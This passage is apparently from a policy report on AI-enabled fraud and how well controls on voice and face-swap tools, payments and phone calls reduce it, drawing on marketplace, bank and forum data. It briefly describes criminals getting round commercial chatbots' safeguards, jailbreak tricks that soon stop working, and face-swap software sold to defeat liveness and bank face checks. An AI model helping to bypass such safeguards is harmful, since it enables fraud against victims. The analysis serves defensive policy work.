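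Chatbots are the best-documented example. The security company Trend Micro reviewed the market at the end of 2025 and found, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, that sellers of "uncensored" chatbots mostly relied on commercial AI platforms whose safeguards they had learned to get round. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes people who said they had developed one such chatbot and admitted that it ran on a free model and that anyone could do as well or better by tricking ChatGPT.

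Other companies sell scam gangs a complete set of office software. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about two such products, 007TG and KT. Its *Deceptive by Design* (2026) describes how companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scam operations. *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, tells the story of Safeer, an Indian man who used KT. Traffickers took him to a compound in Myanmar, where he had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. In a month he contacted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries. KT kept track of the conversations and drafted Ella's replies, which he pasted in.

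Safeer did not need an account with an AI company. To refuse him, the company would have had to recognise the software firm between them, and KT could use more than one company's model. A voice-cloning service could have the same difficulty with a customer who resells its voices.

The 007TG catalogue also includes a program that moves chat histories and customer records to a new account after a platform bans the old one. Its makers evidently expect their customers to lose accounts regularly.

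### Haotian AI

Haotian AI, a company based in Cambodia, sells software that changes a person's face during a live video call. Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology site 404 Media, spent weeks talking to its sellers on the messaging app Telegram and obtained a copy. In *‘HELLO BOSS’*, he describes a Microsoft Teams call in which he saw his own face, including his stubble and the bags under his eyes, on another man's body. The face remained convincing when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin.

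The software also works on WhatsApp and Zoom. Huxiu reports that the sellers recreated Cox's face from a selfie within a day, and that a detection program that is normally 89.1% accurate judged almost all of Haotian's samples genuine. The face can still distort when the user spreads their fingers in front of it. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* reports that Hong Kong police once advised people to ask suspicious callers to wave a hand in front of their face, and that Haotian responded with advertisements showing its faces passing the test.

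A year's licence costs $1,998 and a custom face another $498, and the company accepts only cryptocurrency. Its earlier prices ranged from $1,200 to $9,900. The company's wallet has taken in more than $4 million since October 2023, and Huxiu infers from this that it has had nearly 2,000 customers. The number could be much lower, because some customers bought custom faces, paid the older prices or renewed. If customers spent $4,000 each on average, there would have been about 1,000 of them.

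According to beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, 404 Media concluded that Haotian probably built its product on open-source face swap tools. Customers are therefore paying mainly for help. Haotian's staff install the software remotely, update it as better models appear, and will visit customers in person in parts of Cambodia.

This weakens one of the better arguments for restricting commercial services, which is that many fraudsters lack the skill to run free software. A gang can buy that skill from someone else for about $2,000 a year, and a single fraud the size of Sharon Brightwell's would pay for seven years of it.

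Haotian has also survived several attempts to cut it off. It was one of thousands of merchants in the network around Huione Guarantee, a criminal marketplace that closed in May 2025. Its main Telegram channel disappeared after Wired asked about it for an investigation published in December 2025. By April 2026 Haotian was selling a new service for getting past banks' face checks, and in September Huxiu found that related Telegram groups had more than 10,000 members. Many of these members are probably curious onlookers or rival sellers, but Haotian could clearly still reach customers.

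If Haotian did close, its customers could try a competitor. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted more than ten sellers of deepfake software who were working with fraud groups in Southeast Asia or hoped to, according to National Technology News' *Telegram increasingly used by gangs in Southeast Asia, warns UN*. The competitors may not be as good. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analysed 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were still imperfect, though some were convincing in real time.

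### People hired to wear the face

A live face swap still needs a person whose general appearance isn't too far from the target's. Scam companies hire such people and call them AI models. These workers make the video and voice calls and let the company use their pictures.

Hundreds of men and women looking for such work have posted videos of themselves on one Telegram recruitment channel, according to Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job*. The blogger recognised one of them as the face in an attempted investment scam against his mother two months earlier.

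Some human models have asked scam bosses for as much as $6,000 a month. At that rate, ten days of a model's work costs as much as a year of Haotian's software. Even at several times its current price, the software would be a small part of the cost of these calls.

A gang that lost its face swap software could still run romance scams by choosing a human model first and building the false identity around her real face. It could also go back to impersonating officials from a fake office. Huxiu describes compounds that set one up with a national flag on the wall and a man in uniform at the desk. Haotian's software makes the office unnecessary, and the company has demonstrated it as a way to pose as at least one American police department. Neither human models nor fake offices would let a gang copy a particular finance chief, as the Arup fraudsters did.

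Lone offenders can now hire help as well. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes an advertisement offering independent scammers a person, hired by the month, to be the face of the scam and make voice and video calls. ("Pig butchering" is the criminals' name for building up a victim's trust before persuading them to invest.) Crackdowns on the large compounds may have encouraged this trade, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

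### After Huione Guarantee closed

Huione Guarantee is the clearest example of what sellers do when they lose their marketplace. It opened in 2021 as a network of Chinese-language Telegram groups where merchants sold stolen data, software and money laundering services. The marketplace held a deposit from each merchant, which it could use to compensate customers who didn't get what they had paid for. In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, Tom Robinson, a founder of the blockchain-tracing company Elliptic, puts its total transactions at $31 billion or more, which would make it the largest illegal online market ever.

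On 1 May 2025, the US Treasury moved to cut off Huione's parent company from American banks. On 13 May, Telegram removed the channels of Huione Guarantee and a rival, Xinbi. Huione announced that it was closing and encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, a marketplace in which it had bought a 30% stake in December 2024.

The merchants moved quickly. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that daily payments rose almost 70-fold into Tudou and almost 90% into Xinbi. Former Huione sellers appeared on Tudou using the same cryptocurrency wallets.

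Two tracing companies disagree about what happened to Huione after the ban. TRM Labs found that Huione's payments settled at $30 million a day, half the 2024 peak but the same level as just before the ban. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that Elliptic found payments to Huione dropped to almost nothing while Tudou's grew to match Huione's old volume. The companies may have assigned some of the same wallets to different markets, since TRM Labs thought Huione was probably operating through Tudou. Elliptic's figures amount to nearly total displacement within about six weeks, while TRM Labs' figures suggest that the trade grew.

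Tudou closed in January 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Robinson estimates that it had handled another $14.6 billion by then, or about $60 million a day, equal to Huione's peak. Flare's *The Tudou Succession* gives a lower total of roughly $12 billion, or about $50 million a day. Three platforms then announced they had taken over Tudou, but much of its trade went to Xinbi.

Xinbi opened new Telegram channels after the ban, and in 2026 it was handling $35 million a day and had more than half a million users. That volume is well below Tudou's average, so the second closure may have reduced the trade, or some of the trade may have moved to smaller markets. Robinson said in The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) that about as many markets were operating as before. Owners are harder for a marketplace to replace than channels, and Chinese authorities had also pursued the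 people involved, securing the extradition of Huione's chairman in April 2026.

Robinson reports that when Telegram was asked why it had not closed Xinbi's new channels, it said it had decided to stop prohibiting these markets, arguing that they helped Chinese users move money abroad despite their government's limits. So a seller turned away in May 2025 could return to the same app.

These figures mostly reflect money laundering, which is the marketplaces' main business. Haotian's $4 million in sales is about one dollar for every 7,750 that passed through Huione, so sales of face swap software could have stopped without visibly changing the totals. The figures do show that a seller who loses one marketplace can soon find another with the same customers. Haotian's prices also show no sign of scarcity, although its old and new packages may not be equivalent. By contrast, when American authorities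 interrupted the supply of methamphetamine chemicals in 1995, the drug's price tripled.

### What happens to banned accounts

Companies that ban scammers seldom learn where they go next. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that the company banned in February 2025. Their users had translated and written messages for romance and investment scams. In 2026 OpenAI found another network in the Cambodian border town of Poipet, which had used ChatGPT to produce fake passports, legal notices and trading screens, according to Huxiu. No evidence connects the two groups. But all 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards were using ChatGPT, so bans had not stopped them from using it.

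A banned user can buy another account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts on cybercrime forums, along with requests for help evading bans.

Some voice companies' only safeguard is closing accounts after misuse, which leaves fraudsters free to open new ones. A consent check on each cloned voice is harder to get round by opening a new account, because the fraudster still has to pass it.

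### What forum users say

Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence on offenders outside the big scam organisations. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words connected with AI, and kept 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers analysed a sample of 3,203, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. The team later extended the search to July 2026. They also tried sorting the discussions with a language model, but its categories were almost always wrong, so the main findings rest on human reading.

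Hughes and colleagues found much less change than the publicity might have led them to expect. AI coding tools saved time for people who could already program. Beginners got more use from ready-made scripts that had circulated for years than from AI. Coding assistants became common on the forums in 2026, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results from them. AI made the most difference in activities that were already automated, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and some romance scams.

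Restrictions did hinder users. From late 2024, users complained that tricks for getting past chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to free models that ran on their own computers but were slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to limit large-scale misuse, even though determined users can defeat them.

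This supports restricting chatbots, but it may not apply to voice models. The free chatbots were a poor substitute, while some free voice models scored close to the best private ones in the tests described earlier. Being refused by a commercial voice service should therefore hinder a capable fraudster less.

Voice cloning was a small and steady topic on the forums. Most talk of using deepfakes for fraud was speculation about news reports, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups commit most deepfake fraud. One exception was a seller of sexual content who used fake identities. The seller started with simple deepfakes, spent the earnings on a better computer and software, and then answered customers in a cloned voice. A few customers who demanded proof got a live video call with a swapped face.

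The forums are open to anyone, so they reveal little about closed groups, and people with a profitable method have a reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods would normally have led to guides and products for sale, and they found very few. That argument is stronger for beginners than for organised gangs. Haotian had been selling face swaps in Telegram groups for most of the period they studied, and its customers did not need an open forum.

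### Who would switch, carry on or give up?

The evidence supports different values of *s*, the share who find another source, for organised groups and casual offenders. For a gang with callers, money and a technician, *s* is probably close to 1. Such a gang can buy a replacement with installation included, and the marketplaces that sell one recovered within weeks. Most of the few gangs that failed to find one would carry on by hiring models and actors or by sending text messages. Almost none would give up, because they would still have to pay for everything else.

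*s* is harder to estimate for casual offenders. If only one or two companies tightened their checks, these offenders could switch to another website as easily as a gang could, so *s* would be high for them too. If every commercial service tightened its checks, they would have to set up free software or pay someone like Haotian. Many would probably not bother, judging by the frustration on the forums and by the customers who left attack-for-hire sites when payment became awkward.

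The table estimates this for a restriction on all the commercial services. The shares are judgements, since nobody has measured them. The last column uses the formula from the previous section, assuming that half of all attempts are denied the tool (*d* = 0.5) and that attempts without it succeed 60% as often as attempts with it.

| Offenders | *s*: find another source | *o*: go on without it | *g*: give up | Clone frauds prevented |
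|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised groups | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2% |
| Casual offenders | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 21% |
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11% |

The overall effect depends on who commits these frauds. If casual offenders committed half of them, the restriction would prevent about 11%. If organised groups committed nine in ten, which fits the forum evidence better, it would prevent about 4%.

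Even the 2% for organised groups may be too high, because *d* is probably lower for them. A gang that runs Haotian's software on its own computer never goes through a commercial company's checks. If the restriction denied gangs the tool in only a tenth of their attempts, it would prevent 0.4% of their clone frauds.

Closing a seller like Haotian would affect some of those gangs. Its customers could still download the open-source tools, but they would lose the seller's help in making them work. The gangs that rely most on that help would struggle the most, at least until another seller offered the same service.

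Casual offenders' *s* is likely to rise. Rented face models already give a lone scammer a capability that once required a scam compound, and each improvement in coding assistants makes free software easier to install. A restriction that turns away many amateurs today could turn away far fewer in a few years, even if companies enforce it just as strictly.

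## Do controls on phone calls and payments work better?

A gang with a free voice model can clone a voice without anyone's permission, but it still needs a phone company or messaging service to call a family, and usually a bank to receive the money. It needs these whether the caller uses a clone, an actor or an ordinary lie. In the earlier calculation, a restriction on voice models affected only the share of attempts that used a clone (*a*), which is probably between 1% and 8%. A control on payments affects close to 100% of attempts.

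Controls at these stages may also displace less fraud, because fraudsters can get a voice model from many suppliers or run one on their own computer, whereas banks and phone companies have to follow common rules. Getting around a bank's controls is also riskier or harder for the fraudster. Police can catch a courier who collects cash, a transfer abroad gives the bank another reason to ask questions, and many victims would have to learn how to buy cryptocurrency. However, when chip cards were introduced, much of the card fraud moved online even though banks controlled the terminals.

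### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Under an earlier voluntary code, many banks refunded their own customers, but receiving banks generally paid nothing, so they had less reason to look for money mules among their account holders.

The regulator that introduced the rule commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the account holder makes. The evaluators collected monthly figures on Faster Payments, the system behind most British bank transfers. In the rule's first year, losses were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in the last nine months of 2023, after allowing for the usual summer peak. Losses per £1 million sent fell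 from £181 to £116.

The rule began for every bank at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics instead checked whether the new costs had led to larger cuts at the firms that had received the most fraud for their size. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. Interviews add some support. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new fraud controls.

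The banks' figures seem to contradict the evaluation, but they date frauds later. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, puts losses from authorised transfers at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19%. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the case, while the evaluators counted it when the money left the account. In one claims company's cases, victims of investment scams took about 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule.

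For a consistent comparison, the evaluators counted only scams that victims reported within six months. The 21% figure therefore excludes many investment scams, the largest category in the UK Finance figures, which grew by 40% in 2025. UK Finance reasonably objects that transaction dates alone give an incomplete picture.

### Where the money went instead

If fraudsters moved to other ways of taking money, losses from those methods should have risen. The table compares British losses in 2023 and 2025, in millions of pounds. The first two rows come from Frontier Economics and the others from UK Finance.

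| Route | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal transfers to foreign accounts | 21 | 60 | +39 |
| Transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges | 59 | 153 | +94 |
| Card fraud | 551 | 595 | +44 |
| Break-ins to online, phone and mobile banking | 152 | 104 | −47 |

The increase looks like displacement, because the rule doesn't cover foreign transfers and losses on them had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023. If the rule caused the whole increase, 53% of the £73 million moved abroad, leaving a net reduction of £34 million a year, or about 10% of the original losses.

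A move to cryptocurrency is harder to judge. An increase of £94 million would cancel the whole gain, but most banks already include these payments in the data behind the £73 million, so subtracting them would count many of them twice. They had also been growing since spring 2023, before the regulator settled the rule's final form. There is little sign of a move to cards, because card spending also rose and card fraud fell from 5.8p to 5.7p per £100 spent.

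The Payment Systems Regulator accepts in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that criminals are adapting. Even so, the 10% reduction in Britain is about four times the 2.4% in the earlier table, the best result for a restriction on voice models. The comparison is rough, because the British figure measures money lost rather than the number of frauds, and it includes scams that involve no impersonation, such as fake online shops.

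### Checking the payee's name

Britain's largest banks have checked payees' names since 2020. The bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. This helps when a victim means to pay a real person or company and a fraudster supplies the wrong account number. It doesn't help when the victim is tricked into investing with a fake firm, because the names match.

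The British figures fit this difference. Losses to scams that redirect a payment, including impersonation of banks, police, relatives and chief executives, fell from about £160 million in 2024 to £139 million in 2025. These scams accounted for more than half of transfer losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams rose from about £324 million in 2024 to £437 million in 2025. That rise is more than five times the fall in losses to redirected payments, so displacement can explain only a small part of it.

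Losses in both of UK Finance's main impersonation categories fell to their lowest level since 2020, even though cheap voice cloning became available during these years. This suggests that ordinary controls can contain the kinds of fraud where a cloned voice is most useful. But nobody has isolated the effect of name checks. UK Finance's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025) partly credits education campaigns, and some gangs may have moved to investment scams because they pay better.

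A fraudster can also prepare the victim for the check. For example, a caller posing as a lawyer can give the victim the real name on a mule's account and say it belongs to a colleague.

### Freezing money after it has gone

When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has moved on, the team may contact the next bank. The FBI reports that in 2025 the team froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.164 billion that fraudsters tried to steal in 3,900 cases.

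Reporting one fraud can protect other victims. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudster's account, and the team had the account frozen. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the money.

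The 58% comes from an unusual group of cases that made up 0.4% of the complaints the FBI received that year, with an average attempted theft of about $298,000. The frozen money equaled about 3% of all reported losses. In Britain, where the data cover a much wider range of victims, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

Freezing payments suits some cloned-voice frauds better than other scams, because a parent fooled by a cloned voice often learns the truth within hours, while an investor may trust a fake account for months. But it could not have helped Sharon Brightwell, who paid in cash.

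### Cash and cryptocurrency

Cash and cryptocurrency are the biggest gaps in payment controls. In 2025, the FBI received about 725 complaints about scams that use couriers to collect gold or cash. Losses totaled $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses.

Bank staff can still intervene before the victim hands over the money. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, they call the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls, and UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. Brightwell's callers evidently expected the bank to ask questions, since they told her not to say what the cash was for.

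Ordinary money also enters cryptocurrency through machines that exchange cash for it. Australia had more than 2,000 of these machines in 2026. Police in Tasmania looked into the state's 15 heaviest users and found that all were scam victims. The financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC has since limited cash transactions to A$5,000 and required scam warnings. It reports that the machines' operators are intervening earlier but gives no figure for the change in losses.

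The FBI contacts people it believes are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, but that depends on how much more they would have paid without the warning. The estimated savings equal about 3% of the $7.2 billion lost to such scams that year.

### Blocking calls

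Australia has the most useful figures on phone controls. A code there has required phone companies to detect and block scam calls since 2020, and it later added scam text messages. The companies reported blocking 492.7 million calls in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many frauds the blocking prevented.

*Targeting scams* (2026), by Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, uses reports to the government's Scamwatch service to compare how scammers reached their victims in 2024 and 2025. Losses to scams that began with a phone call fell by 32.4%, while losses to those that began online rose by 21.8%. Reports of scam texts fell by 62%, but the money lost to them increased. Blocking probably stopped many crude mass messages but not the more convincing ones, and some scammers probably moved online.

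Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 to coordinate banks, phone companies, online platforms and police. Total reported losses in Australia fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, then rose to A$2.18 billion in 2025. The competition regulator (ACCC), which runs the centre, emphasises in *Continued action critical to combat fraud* that losses are still 29.7% below their peak. Advocates at Consumer Action reply in *Wrong direction* (2026) that losses are rising again.

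Neither comparison shows what the programme achieved. Call blocking had already begun when losses rose from A$1.8 billion in 2021 to their 2022 peak, and some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The centre suggests that people might report fewer scams for reasons including better blocking, tiredness with reporting, other places to complain and AI that makes scams harder to recognise. Scamwatch losses were 17% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the National Anti-Scam Centre cautions in *Thousands of scam websites taken down* against drawing much from one quarter.

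Phone networks can also check the caller's number. Since 2021, large US phone companies have had to attach digital signatures to calls so that the receiving company can tell whether the caller is entitled to the number. This makes spoofing harder, which should matter because caller ID made people more likely to fall for the fake calls in the Arizona experiment. But a fraudster who calls from a genuine number can still have a valid signature.

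In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling makes it easier to take legal action against callers the authorities can identify, but fraud gangs phoning from abroad were already breaking more serious laws.

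American losses to government impersonation scams rose from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, after both measures were in place. The measures were not enough to prevent this increase, but the figures don't show whether either one reduced fraud, because some of these scams begin by email or text and losses might have risen further without the measures.

In Britain, by contrast, the share of transfer losses from frauds that began with a call or text fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. But the share with no known origin rose from 4% to 24%, and if many of those frauds also began with a call or text, the true share may have changed little.

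### Checking with the real person

Some companies require staff to confirm any unusual payment by calling the requester on a number the staff already have. Families can do the same, or agree on a password that a relative must give in an emergency. Both methods work however good the fake is. A caller with a better cloned voice still wouldn't know the family's password. The hand-waving test, however, could stop working if sellers of face swaps improve their software.

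Checks of this kind exposed both the Arup and the Brightwell frauds, but only after the victims had paid.

None of the experiments on synthetic callers tested a password or a call-back rule. The nearest evidence is the ViKing experiment, in which a warning about earlier scam calls more than halved the share of people who gave away information. But that was a laboratory exercise in which participants had just been warned, and a family might agree on a password years before it needs one.

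Fraudsters would also try to talk their way past the check. A caller posing as a sobbing daughter could plausibly claim to have forgotten the password, or say that the police have taken her phone to explain why she won't answer it. A firm rule should work better in a company, where a clerk can refuse to pay without abandoning a relative. The rule has to cover orders from superiors as well, because the Arup employee believed that he was following such orders.

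### What the controls cost

Payment controls also affect honest customers. Frontier Economics found more delays and questions, mainly for payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, foreign transfers and customers whom banks considered at risk. People still used Faster Payments more than before, and there was little sign that refunds had made them careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not been careful enough, although some banks found that exception hard to use.

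British banks spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on the extra fraud prevention, claims handling and paperwork. To estimate the benefit, Frontier Economics took the £73 million reduction in losses, added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted the £39 million increase in foreign transfers. The result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million a year.

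This leaves out the cost of delayed payments, which the regulator had earlier estimated at £6 million to £25 million a year. Including it would probably turn the balance negative. But fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the true benefit is larger. The case for the rule also rests on fairness to victims. In the rule's first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the losses it covers (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

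UK Finance points out that refunds don't recover the money from the gangs. It wants online platforms and phone companies to share the cost of refunds, since 66% of British transfer frauds begin online. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on changes to its rules in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### Where model restrictions could help

Restrictions on voice and video models could help most where these controls are weak, as with investment fraud. Name checks don't stop it, and it often relies on fake celebrity videos, which generation services could refuse to make. Platforms can also remove fraudulent advertisements, and one major platform detected 30% more of them when it tested intelligence from UK Finance.

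Face swaps also threaten payment controls. Banks increasingly ask new customers for a selfie, and the security company BioCatch warns in the UK Finance report that criminals use deepfakes to pass this check. A gang that can open accounts under false identities needs fewer money mules. Limiting the tools that defeat these checks could therefore hinder frauds in which the victim never sees or hears a fake, although Haotian and its competitors would remain available.

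The threat to voice checks has not yet shown up in British losses. Fraud through telephone banking fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes this partly to software that recognises customers' voices and partly to fewer people banking by phone.

Voice companies could also help banks find the accounts that gangs use. A company that catches a customer cloning a stranger's voice may know how that customer paid. If the law allowed the company to share the payment details, a bank might be able to link them to a mule account and freeze it before the next victim pays.
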